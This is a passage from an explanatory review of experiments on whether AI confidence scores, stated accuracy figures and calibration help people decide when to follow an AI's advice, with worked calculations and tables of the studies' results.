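The researchers' explanation is that the same cases were hard for people and for the AI. People were less accurate than the AI in all five confidence bands, though the gap was smaller in the low ones. The most accurate policy was therefore to follow the AI every time, even when its confidence score was low.

This explains only why extra caution at low scores could not help. The scores also made people switch to the AI's answer more often at high scores, where its accuracy advantage over them was largest, and that should have raised final accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say that people and the AI rarely disagreed on these cases, so there were few answers to change.

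A short calculation shows how much improvement to expect. When there are two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the person switches in a fraction s of these disagreements, without being able to tell who is right, then

final accuracy = h + s × (a − h)

where h is the person's accuracy and a is the AI's. The person gains a fraction s of the AI's lead. The next table applies this formula to invented figures that resemble the experiment: people average 65%, the AI averages 75%, and the AI leads in every band.

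| AI's confidence | AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Switch rate without score | Switch rate with score | Final accuracy without score | Final accuracy with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 53% | 50% | 40% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 59% | 50% | 50% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 70–80% | 75% | 65% | 50% | 50% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 71% | 50% | 70% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
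| 90–100% | 95% | 77% | 50% | 80% | 86.0% | 91.4% |

Over all five bands, final accuracy rises only from 70% to 71.6%, even though the person has become much more selective. Someone who ignored the scores and always followed the AI would get 75%.

The experiment would probably have missed an improvement of that size. Each person judged 40 cases, so chance alone gives one person's accuracy a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The comparison between the 36 people who saw scores and the 36 who did not therefore has a margin of error of about three points in either direction. In the most realistic condition, where people saw the answer of an AI that had all the attributes, only nine people saw scores and nine did not, so the margin is about six points. Zhang and colleagues also analyzed the difference between each person's final accuracy and the AI's accuracy on the same cases, which removes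 some of the chance variation, and again found no effect. Still, the experiment rules out only a large benefit. The change in switching is much better established because it was large (p < .001 for the difference in pattern between the groups).

The condition with the missing attribute seems to test this explanation directly. If confidence scores fail because people have nothing to add, the scores should help more when people know something the AI does not. In this condition, participants saw marital status, the most important attribute in the data, but the AI did not. The screen labeled it "extra information for you". Scores still did not help these participants more than the others, and people relied on the AI just as much as when it had all the attributes.

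However, knowing the missing attribute gave people very little advantage. Without marital status, the AI's accuracy on test data fell from 84% to 83%, presumably because other attributes, such as age and sex, carry much of the same information. Even someone who combined marital status perfectly with the AI's prediction could expect to gain only about one percentage point on ordinary cases, and perhaps more on the harder mix in the experiment. The margin of error for this comparison was again about six points. The condition shows that telling people they have extra information is not enough, but it hardly tests what would happen if that information were valuable. Zhang and colleagues accept that the advantage may have been too small and leave the question to future work.

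Alternatively, people may have been right on some of the cases the AI got wrong but unable to tell which ones. The average accuracy in each band doesn't show whether this happened.

### Two later versions of the income task

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with 94 people, of whom 50 saw the AI's confidence and 44 saw only its predictions. The AI's scores were calibrated, as in the earlier example, and averaged 60% on half of the 20 cases and 90% on the other half. Participants saw the true answer to only two practice cases, and neither group received an overall accuracy figure, so the experiment compares having a confidence score with having neither a score nor an accuracy figure.

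People who saw scores overrelied on the AI less and underrelied on it more than people who did not, and their final accuracy was about the same. The researchers suggest that the scores made people aware of the AI's uncertainty and so led them to rely on it less in general.

That reaction was damaging to accuracy because the AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer on those 15 as underreliance and every one on the other five as overreliance. People therefore had to reduce overreliance by three percentage points to offset each extra point of underreliance.

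In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, scores made people follow the AI more, possibly because participants already knew from the practice cases and feedback that the AI made mistakes. A 60% score would then have been little surprise, and a high score would have given them reason to trust the AI more than usual. For Ma and colleagues' participants, the first low score may have been the first clear sign that the AI was unreliable. This explanation is conjecture because the two experiments also differed in their cases and payments. Ma and colleagues paid a bonus only for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by always following an AI that was right 75% of the time.

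They chose their sample size to detect a standardized difference of 0.6, which is fairly large, so they too could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

Participants also rated how sure they were of their own first answers. People whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly had higher overreliance and underreliance. This may show that people need to judge themselves well to use advice well, but these measures also depend on how good people are at the task unaided. Seeing the AI's confidence did not improve the match between people's own confidence and their accuracy.

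Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, reported a more favorable result. They raised the income threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation and randomly assigned 112 people to four displays. The first showed only the AI's prediction. The second added its confidence score, the third added its recall for each class (for example, the share of high earners it correctly identifies), and the fourth added charts explaining the prediction. Participants practiced on 12 cases with the true answers and then judged 16 more without them. The AI was right 75% of the time on the selected cases, and people's accuracy was similar.

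People's final accuracy was significantly above the AI's 75% when they saw a confidence score, but not when they saw the prediction alone. Both groups did significantly better with the AI's help than they had done alone. Showing that the score made a difference would require comparing the two groups directly. That one group reached significance and the other narrowly missed it is weak evidence, particularly with around 28 people in each.

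The score did change how much people reported relying on the AI, but only in one of the four groups. Participants rated their reliance from 1 to 7 after every case. In the group that saw only the prediction and the score, reliance was 9.8% higher when the AI was confident than when it was not. There was virtually no difference in the other three groups, although two of them also saw the score, one with recall and the other with recall and explanations. The third saw only predictions, so its members could not know how confident the AI was.

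Papantonis and Belle think that people who saw only a score based their reliance on it because they had no other way to judge the AI, while the additional information made others more cautious about the score. If so, a figure for the AI's general performance can weaken the effect of a per-case score. But Zhang and colleagues' participants had accuracy figures and still followed the scores, so not every kind of accuracy information has this effect. Self-reported reliance is also a different measure from the switch rate.

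People's own confidence affected their reported reliance on the AI more than the AI's confidence did. Averaged over all four displays, reported reliance was 7.8% lower when people were confident in their own answer and 2.4% higher when the AI was confident. The AI's help improved accuracy most clearly when the person was unsure and the AI was confident. Accuracy barely changed in the opposite case.

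Using a score well thus involves comparing the AI's confidence with one's own, which could be difficult if the two are not independent. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines how people's confidence in themselves tends to move towards the confidence the AI displays. A low score might then make people doubt their own answer along with the AI's, just when they need to decide which to trust. Whether this explains the small benefits in the income task is unknown.

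### Following the score or judging the case

In a study without a no-score group, people may appear to follow the score when they are responding to the case. Price's experiment shows how large this effect can be. One hundred young adults had to find the best of 15 prescription drug plans in a table, with a computer aid that recommended one. Four groups saw the aid's confidence, each in a different form (a number, a pie chart, a verbal category or a face), and a fifth saw no score. The researchers told all five groups that the aid was mostly reliable but didn't give them an accuracy figure.

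For half of the 60 questions, the scores were calibrated, so the aid was right on 25% of the questions scored 25%, 50% of those scored 50%, and 75% of those scored 75%. A score could be below 50% because there were more than two possible answers. Participants could agree with the aid, disagree, or first look at four other suggestions. Price turned their choices into a reliance scale from 1 (disagreeing at once) to 4 (agreeing at once).

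| Aid's accuracy on these questions | Average reliance with a score | Average reliance without a score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| 50% | 2.62 | 2.49 |
| 75% | 3.15 | 2.94 |

People who saw no score still relied on the aid more when it was more accurate. Nearly three-quarters of the increase in reliance from the top row to the bottom row appears without any score. Participants could check the recommended plan against the requirements in the question, so they often noticed when the advice was wrong. Average accuracy on these questions was about 71% with a score and 69% without. The type of display made no difference to reliance either. Price concluded that people may not have been using the scores at all, and recommended testing any confidence display against a group without one.

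An earlier experiment by Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had no such group, although each of its 41 students also judged some images without the aid. The students saw a simulated radar image for one second, then the aid's estimate of the chance that it contained an enemy target. On average, they reported a target in 18.4 of 24 clear images when the estimate was 75%, in 12.5 when it was 50%, and in 8.2 when it was 25%.

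The images really did contain 18, 12 and 6 targets, and people could see some of them, so these numbers don't establish that reliance on the score was well calibrated. The score's effect on judgment is clearer in the images without a target. Participants wrongly reported a target in 63% of them when the estimate was 75%, but in only 26% when it was 25%.

Spain and Bliss describe these false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence. That seems too harsh, because someone who uses a score correctly should need less evidence to report a target when a target is more likely. Only 6 of the 24 images with a 75% estimate had no target, compared with 18 of those with a 25% estimate. The false-alarm percentages therefore amount to about four false alarms at the 75% estimate and five at the 25% estimate, so the number of false alarms did not increase with the score.

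The same figures suggest that participants used the scores too little. They imply an accuracy of about 70% on clear images with estimates of 75% or 25%. On blurred images, the accuracy figures are about 64% and 53%. Anyone who ignored the image and reported a target when the estimate was 75% and no target when it was 25% would have been right 75% of the time. The students took some account of the scores but kept relying on images in which they could see very little.

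### Why the pilots may have benefited

Only the pilots clearly made better decisions because of the scores. No experiment has varied the features that distinguish their task from predicting income, so any explanation for the difference in results is conjecture.

The most plausible explanation is that the pilots had more information to check. They could consult the additional information on the panel and see how the aircraft responded to their first action. A low score indicated when this was worth the effort. In the income task, people who saw a low score could only look again at the eight attributes the AI had already used. On this view, the pilots gathered some of their complementary knowledge during the task, when a low score prompted them to look for it.

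A confidence score may help most when people can check the AI's advice but do not have time to check all of it. Price's participants could check the drug plans, but the scores did not help them. They typically used about 30 of the 45 seconds they had for each question, so they had time to examine the aid's recommendation whether its confidence was high or low. The pilots were busy flying, and the accuracy-only group was most prone to follow bad advice when the workload was high, which fits this explanation.

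*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a more recent experiment on breast-cancer diagnosis, supports part of this. Participants agreed with the AI less often and took longer over their diagnoses when its confidence was low. High scores had no significant effect on agreement, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' data they accounted for most of the effect. Participants performed slightly worse with high scores, and the results do not show that the extra time spent on low-confidence cases improved the diagnoses.

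The pilots could also reverse a wrong first response before it did lasting harm, and they did so more often when they had scores. Participants in the online tasks gave one final answer. Expertise may have mattered too, because instructor pilots know how an aircraft should behave, while few people have practice guessing strangers' incomes from census records.

The difference may also be smaller than it looks. The pilots' result comes from one experiment with 30 people, and the income experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) still describes the connection between calibration, trust and AI-assisted decisions as relatively under-explored, and cites Zhang and colleagues' 2020 finding that scores help calibrate trust but do not by themselves improve decisions.

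## Experiments that show accuracy and confidence together

An AI product can show its overall accuracy alongside a confidence score for each answer. The two figures may suggest different levels of trust, as when an AI with a stated accuracy of 60% gives an answer with 95% confidence. If people go by the accuracy figure, they cannot rely on some of the AI's answers more than others. Experiments with accuracy figures alone show how strongly people respond to them.

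### Accuracy figures without confidence scores

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with almost 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one of the two people wanted to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw the AI's answer, without a confidence score, and could change their own. After the first 20 dates, they learned their own accuracy and the AI's on those dates.

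In the first experiment, all 1,994 participants saw the same AI answers. The researchers told four groups that the AI's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave a fifth group no figure. In the first half, people who had read 90% or 95% switched to the AI's answer more often than the others, and stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switch rates. Everyone then learned that the AI had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates, and in the second half stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4%. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference in either half.

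In this experiment, people who read a low accuracy figure (60% or 70%) behaved much like those who read none. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), however, cites earlier work in which any accuracy figure made people rely on the AI more, even 50% on a task with two possible answers.

The other two experiments varied the observed accuracy. When the AI had been right on all of the first 20 dates, people told it was 90% accurate still switched more in the second half than people told it was 60% accurate. When it had been right on only 55% of them, this difference disappeared. A wider gap in stated accuracy, 50% versus 90%, still had an effect when the observed accuracy was 55%. Observed accuracy affected the switch rate regardless of the stated accuracy.

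In the first experiment, people agreed with the AI more often after the feedback in all ten combinations of stated accuracy and payment, even when they had expected 90% or 95% accuracy and learned that the real figure was 80%. The feedback also showed people their own results, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well as the AI. Yin and colleagues think that people compare the AI's observed accuracy with their own. The one exception was that people who had read 90% and then saw 55% did not clearly increase their reliance, even if they had done worse than 55% themselves.

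People who know an AI's accuracy can still perform well below it when they use its answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel of a pattern. The students knew that the AI was about 76% accurate. They got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. Adding an explanation of each answer did not improve their accuracy further (48.8%).

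Most of the gap between 49.8% and 76% has a cause other than underreliance. The 76% was a rough average for two AIs. One had scored 87.9% on a large set of test puzzles, and the other had solved 10 of the 16 puzzles in the study. Each student also worked in two blocks, and a block ended once the student had disagreed with the AI four times. The detailed analysis covers 206 disagreements, and its percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of them. Always taking the AI's answer would therefore have given 52% accuracy on those puzzles, compared with the students' 50%.

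The students were still far from selective about when to follow the AI. When they disagreed with it, they ended up with the correct answer 65% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Every group was shown the 76% figure, so the study does not show how much that figure contributed.

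### Varying all three figures at once

Rechkemmer and Yin added confidence scores to the speed-dating task and randomly assigned 1,224 people to eight groups, one for each combination of confidence range, stated accuracy and observed accuracy. The AI's confidence scores were always between 0.5 and 0.8 in half of the groups and between 0.8 and 1 in the other half. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. The AI was right about either 11 or 19 of the first 20 dates, for an observed accuracy of 55% or 95%.

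For each date, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's answer with its confidence score and a reminder of the stated accuracy, and then made a final prediction. They then rated the chance that the AI was right on a scale from 0 to 1. After the first 20 dates, they learned the AI's accuracy and their own, but not which answers had been correct. In the second half, all groups saw the same 20 answers, 16 of them correct, and the screen also showed the observed accuracy from the first half. Participants knew that one of their 40 final predictions, picked at random, would earn them a dollar if it was correct.

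The researchers measured the agreement rate, the switch rate, self-reported trust and belief. Belief is the average of the ratings people gave after each date. Participants reported their trust separately for each half of the experiment.

The table lists the effects that Rechkemmer and Yin found. Each is a Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A dagger marks values whose 95% interval excludes zero.

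| Groups compared | Belief | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First half, AI right on 55%** | | | | |
| High against low confidence scores | 0.72† | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Stated accuracy of 90% against 60% | 0.26† | 0.17† | 0.17† | 0.37† |
| **First half, AI right on 95%** | | | | |
| High against low confidence scores | 0.47† | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Stated accuracy of 90% against 60% | 0.29† | 0.15 | 0.30† | 0.21† |
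| **Second half, all groups** | | | | |
| High against low confidence scores | 0.56† | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy of 90% against 60% | 0.27† | 0.15† | 0.19† | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% against 55% | 0.45† | 0.35† | 0.75† | 0.77† |

Higher confidence scores made people rate the AI's answers as more likely to be correct, but had little effect on whether they switched to those answers. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching (d = 0.75). A randomly chosen person from the 95% accuracy groups would have a higher switch rate than one from the 55% accuracy groups about 70% of the time. For confidence (d = 0.04), the figure is 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

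When the AI was right on 55% of the first 20 dates, a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% raised the switch rate by 5.5 percentage points. This effect had a d of 0.17, which implies a standard deviation of about 32 points. If the standard deviation was the same in the second half, observed accuracy changed the switch rate by about 24 points and confidence changed it by about one. The 95% interval for the effect of confidence, d = −0.08 to 0.15, would then exclude an increase of more than about five points.

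The evidence that stated accuracy matters more than confidence is weaker. In the second half, their effects on switching differ by 0.15 (approximate 95% interval −0.01 to 0.31). Confidence may also have had a small effect on behavior before the feedback. The two first-half effects on agreement, 0.12 and 0.16, each fall just short of statistical significance, but their average of 0.14 has an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.25.

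The effect sizes also depend on how far apart the researchers set the figures. The observed accuracies differed by 40 points, the stated accuracies by 30, and the midpoints of the two score ranges by 25. After allowing for these differences, observed accuracy still had the largest effect, but by a smaller margin.

High confidence scores raised belief more when the stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. A higher stated accuracy increased switching in the second half only if the observed accuracy was also high. Yin and colleagues had found much the same without confidence scores.

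### Was it a mistake to rely on observed accuracy?

Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people put too much weight on an accuracy figure based on only 20 dates. Such a figure is uncertain, but in half of the groups it contradicted the stated accuracy, which made the stated accuracy uncertain too. An AI that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right in only about 1 run in 17,000, and an AI that is right 60% of the time would get 19 or more right in about 1 run in 1,900. A participant who saw either result therefore had good reason to think that the stated figure did not apply to these dates.

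From the feedback, people could also tell whether the AI was more accurate than they were. Without help, they were right on 53.6% of the first 20 dates, so an AI with an observed accuracy of 55% was hardly worth following, while one with 95% was far better.

The AI was right on 80% of the remaining dates in every group, though participants could not know this. They were right on 62.8% of those dates by themselves, so following the AI would have improved their accuracy even when its first half had been disappointing. By the formula given earlier for people who cannot tell good advice from bad, a switch rate 24 points lower lowers final accuracy by about four points.

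### Why confidence changed beliefs but not decisions

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate, and so give confidence less weight when they see both. The wording on the screen encouraged this by presenting the stated accuracy as the result of a test by the researchers, and the score as what "the model believes". Participants in the income study by Papantonis and Belle likewise linked their reported reliance to the score only when they had no other information about the AI's quality.

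However, every group in the speed-dating experiment saw both figures. Without a group that saw only confidence scores, the experiment can't show that the accuracy figure weakened the scores' effect. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* describes the result as a limited impact of presenting confidence together with stated accuracy, but the researchers varied how high the scores were, not whether people saw them. The explanation that people distrusted the scores also fits the belief ratings poorly, because the scores changed people's beliefs roughly twice as much as the stated accuracy did.

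Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, could account for the belief ratings. Participants read a score between 0 and 1 and soon afterwards answered nearly the same question on the same scale, so they may have started from the displayed score and adjusted it. If so, the adjustment was large, since high scores raised belief by only 7.2 points in the groups with the less accurate AI. Self-reported trust, which participants gave at the end on a different scale, did not change with confidence.

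The researchers also propose that people switch only when their belief in the AI's answer passes some threshold. A person who needs to be 80% sure would not switch if a higher score raised their belief from 60% to 67%. A threshold can explain why a change in belief has no visible effect on behavior, but it does not explain the difference between confidence and observed accuracy. Observed accuracy changed belief somewhat less than confidence did (0.45 against 0.56) but changed switching far more. If the belief ratings reflected what people thought, and they switched only above a threshold, similar changes in belief should have led to similar changes in switching.

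The threshold explanation is therefore incomplete without anchoring. People may have copied part of the score into their ratings while basing their decisions on something else, mainly the AI's record in the first half. High scores may also have raised belief mostly on dates where the person already agreed with the AI and had nothing to switch. The average ratings combine agreements and disagreements, so a comparison limited to the disagreements would be a better test.

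### Comparing people is different from comparing cases

Each participant saw either only low confidence scores or only high ones, so the experiment tests whether people follow a generally confident AI more often than a generally unconfident one, not whether each person relies on the AI selectively.

Suppose one person sees confidence scores of 55% and 75% equally often, and another sees scores of 85% and 95% equally often. When they disagree with the AI, both switch to its answer 30% of the time at their lower score and 60% of the time at their higher one. Both use the scores to decide when to switch, but both have an average switch rate of 45%, so comparing their averages would show no effect of confidence.

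Equal averages were also the better response in this experiment, because the AI's answers in the second half were the same for everyone, so an AI with high scores was no more accurate than one with low scores. A person who sees both the scores and the accuracy figure can use the accuracy to correct the scores. For example, if an AI is 80% accurate, scores of 55% and 75% are too low, and adding 15 points to each raises their average to 80%. Someone who is right 63% of the time would override the AI at a score of 55%, but follow it once that score is corrected to 70%.

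The scores would usually have given participants little help in telling correct predictions from wrong ones. They came from four real models, and Rechkemmer and Yin calculated the correlation between score and correctness for each model over the 40 dates. It was 0.64 for a neural network, but only 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 for the other three models, and none of those three differed significantly from zero. Each participant also saw a narrow range of scores, which made the differences harder to notice.

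The results therefore do not conflict with the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each person in that experiment saw both high and low confidence scores and switched more often when the score was high, even though they also had accuracy information.

A loan study gives a closer comparison because its confidence scores varied by case while the stated accuracy stayed fixed. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people approve or reject loan applications, 240 of them with an AI's help. These 240 saw a stated accuracy of 83% and a confidence score with every answer. After eight practice cases with feedback, they decided eight more, four with low confidence scores (9% to 43%) and four with high ones (68% to 85%).

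Participants' final decisions matched the AI's in 84% of high-confidence cases and 61% of low-confidence ones, so a stated accuracy figure does not make people ignore confidence scores. When participants ranked what had mattered to them, they did not place accuracy significantly above confidence, which is further evidence that they do not treat only accuracy as fact.

Participants may have agreed with the AI more often on the high-confidence applications because those were easier to judge, which could explain part of the 23-point difference. They answered each case only once, after seeing the AI's answer, and everyone who had the AI also saw its scores, so the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the scores. The scores were also unusually far apart because they came from a measure of uncertainty rescaled to run from 0 to 100. This is how an AI choosing between two answers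 could have a confidence of 9%, which, taken literally, would be a reason to choose the other answer.

Following the scores did not help these participants. Cau and Spano had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, and it was right on only two of the four high-confidence cases, against three of the four low-confidence ones:

| Cases | AI correct | Final decisions that matched the AI's | Correct final decisions |
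|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 2 of 4 | 84% | 54% |
| Low confidence | 3 of 4 | 61% | 50% |
| All | 5 of 8 | 72% | 52% |

Always agreeing with the AI would have given 62.5% accuracy. Participants lost the most accuracy on the low-confidence cases, where they rejected many correct answers. They responded to the scores as intended, but the scores were misleading on these eight cases.

A study of lie detection seems to show the opposite response. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. A fictitious AI rated each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and participants used the same scale. The AI's accuracy was 54% for some people and 89% for others, while everyone saw all five levels of confidence. Participants' judgments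 were closer to those of the more accurate AI. But the more confident the AI was, the further their judgments were from its own, especially when it had called an account a lie.

This does not necessarily mean that high confidence put people off. A person who always answers halfway between the AI's judgment and the neutral midpoint will give −22.5 when the AI gives −45, and −2.5 when it gives −5. The gap between the two judgments is nine times as large in the confident case, although the AI influenced both answers equally. The greater resistance to accusations is harder to explain this way, because the scale is symmetrical. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people are inclined to believe others and are wary of the social consequences of a false accusation.

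The researchers had also assigned the confidence levels at random, so following confident judgments more than hesitant ones would not make participants more accurate. Participants did lose accuracy by departing from the better AI. With its help, their judgments separated lies from truths with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone.

Even when scores contain useful information, people may leave much of it unused. In another puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues compared groups of 20 students who worked with an AI that was right on six of ten puzzles. Students who saw the AI's probability for every possible answer got 60.5% right, which was not significantly more than students who saw only its prediction. The researchers then applied a simple rule to the first group's results, taking the AI's answer when the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large enough and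 otherwise keeping the student's.

The rule would have raised accuracy to 69.5%. On puzzles the AI had solved, the rule gave the right answer 95% of the time, while the students did so 76% of the time. On puzzles the AI had not solved, the figures were 31% for the rule and 38% for the students. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct advice that the students had rejected. Because the researchers devised the rule after the experiment, it might do less well on new puzzles.

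The same display was less useful in a test with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students who saw the probabilities got 47.0% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction.

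## Experiments that distort the confidence score

The LSAT experiment used different questions and AI answers from the puzzle experiment, so comparing their results can't show how much harm the bad scores did. A cleaner test changes only the scores. Researchers have raised or lowered all the scores, given high scores to wrong answers and low scores to correct ones, and shown high confidence whether the AI was right or wrong.

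Every participant in these experiments saw confidence scores of some kind. The results can show that bad scores are worse than good ones, but not that they are worse than giving people the AI's answers alone or with only an overall accuracy figure.

### Scores ten points too high or too low

A research team in Singapore recruited 126 people online to decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with its confidence score, then gave a final answer. They did this for 10 practice photographs and 30 more, and never learned which answers were correct. Without help, people got 65.1% of the photographs right.

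The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group. Its average confidence score was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third, and individual scores were within 15 points of these averages. The researchers called the scores calibrated if their average matched the AI's accuracy. This standard is looser than requiring a match at every score, so the experiment tests the general level of the scores and not their discrimination.

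| Scores | Switch rate | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (average 70%) | about 59% | about 29% | about 73% | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident (average 80%) | over 60% | about 43% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Underconfident (average 60%) | about 41% | 30% | about 83% | 6.5 points |

The approximate figures are estimates based on significance tests that compare this experiment with a second one.

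Overconfident scores led people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers, and underconfident scores led them to reject more of its correct ones. Each distortion lowered people's accuracy by about five points, with a margin of error of about three points.

The underreliance rates look too high to fit with the switch rates. They make sense if the researchers divided by all 21 photographs that the AI got right, including those where the person had already given the same answer. On that reading, people who saw calibrated scores switched to a correct answer on between five and six of the 30 photographs and to a wrong one on between two and three. Overconfident scores added about one wrong switch and no correct ones. Underconfident scores removed about two correct switches and left the number of wrong ones unchanged.

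This is roughly what would happen if people took the scores at face value. The overconfident scores ran from 65% to 95%, so a person who is right 65% of the time would never see a reason to override the AI. The underconfident scores ran from 45% to 75%, so the same person would often see a reason to override it.

All three groups still did better than they would have alone. Adding the gains to the unaided 65% gives a final accuracy of about 77% with calibrated scores and 72% with either kind of distorted score, compared with 70% for the AI. People and the AI evidently made different mistakes, and people could often tell which of the two was right. They could presumably still do this to some extent without the scores, so people who saw only the AI's answers might have done better or worse than 72%.

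Few participants noticed the distortion. After the ten practice photographs, the researchers asked them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% to 29% of those shown distorted scores chose the right description, slightly less than the 33% expected from guessing.

They had little chance of noticing. Without the correct answers, they could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Even with the correct answers, they would have learned little, because an AI that is 80% accurate gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

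### Telling people that the scores are wrong

A developer could tell people about a distortion they can't detect. The team tried this in a second experiment with 126 new participants. Before the practice photographs, each group read a statement saying whether its AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on the statement and confirm that they understood it. They then received feedback on each of the ten practice photographs and learned how accurate they and the AI had been overall. They again received no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

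About 75% of the people with distorted scores now described them correctly. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the researchers had just told them the answer. The knowledge also did little for their decisions:

| Scores, with disclosure and feedback | Switch rate | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
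| Overconfident | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |
| Underconfident | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |

People who knew that the scores were too high accepted fewer wrong answers than the corresponding group in the first experiment, but they also rejected more correct ones. Their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disclosure may still have helped a little, since the data are consistent with a true improvement of up to about four points. Nothing changed significantly for people with underconfident scores.

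Participants who saw underconfident scores trusted the AI's predictions less than those who saw calibrated scores, although the AI was right 70% of the time for both groups. This is the more surprising result, because someone who learns that an AI is more accurate than its scores suggest has a reason to follow it more often. Trust in the predictions was closely correlated with trust in the scores (0.65), so doubts about the scores seem to have spread to the predictions.

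The researchers suggest that people judge an AI much as they judge a colleague. People may see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill, and lose trust in both cases.

The wording of the disclosure may have contributed. It explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, twice the real one. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an average confidence score of 80% would get 60%, which is below the 65% that people achieved alone and would justify ignoring much of the advice. Subtracting the correct 10 points would have given 70%, still above what people achieved alone.

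This can't explain the results for underconfident scores, because the matching example described an AI with a stated confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 90%. Adding 20 points to those scores would have made people follow the AI more. A general loss of trust better explains that group's behavior. The statement also used the word "unconfident", which sounds like a criticism, and did not explicitly tell users to adjust the scores upward.

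The second experiment combined the statement with feedback on the practice photographs, so their effects can't be separated. It also didn't test whether disclosing a distortion is better than removing the scores, because no group received the feedback and the AI's answers without scores. A developer who knows that the scores are ten points too high can also recalibrate them, so that users don't have to correct for the error themselves.

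### A real network before and after recalibration

A ten-point distortion is close to what developers find in practice. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* used a real neural network whose expected calibration error was 0.089 when predicting rain in Australia and 0.064 when predicting whether borrowers would repay. Recalibration cut both errors to below 0.01 and left the network's accuracy at about 80%.

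In the rain task, participants saw the predicted chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, they rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. After each of the 20 cases, they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the system. Thirty people saw each version of the rain scores, and 35 saw each version of the loan scores.

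Recalibrating the scores made almost no difference to trust. The correlation between each person's ratings and the scores rose marginally in the rain task and fell slightly in the loan task.

The result fits the difficulty of spotting a distortion in the city photographs. When a system is right 80% of the time, chance alone typically moves its accuracy over 20 cases by about nine points, as much as the calibration error in the rain task. Participants saw the outcomes, but 20 of them were too few to reveal an error of this size. (Learning to correct a score takes many more trials.)

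The correlation is also a poor measure of harm from miscalibration. The recalibration method, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of two scores, so a person who reacts more strongly to higher scores will produce a similar correlation before and after recalibration. A person who closely follows overconfident scores will also sometimes be too sure, and so may decide badly despite a high correlation. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that calibration is unimportant for decisions.

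People did react to scores that carried no information. In another group, the outcomes were random, so rain was no more likely when the system predicted a high chance of it. These participants trusted the system significantly less than everyone else, and their decisions followed the scores less closely than did those of people who saw similar probabilities with real outcomes. When people see outcomes, uninformative scores therefore lose some of their influence within 20 cases, but moderately miscalibrated scores do not.

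### Ratings that match or contradict the answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in an experiment with logic puzzles. For each of 20 puzzles with five possible answers, 184 participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated AI that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people had solved only about 26% without help.

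On eight puzzles the AI's confidence rating matched its answer, so it was high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong. On seven the rating was reversed, and on the other five it was medium. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the mismatched ones (0 to 4).

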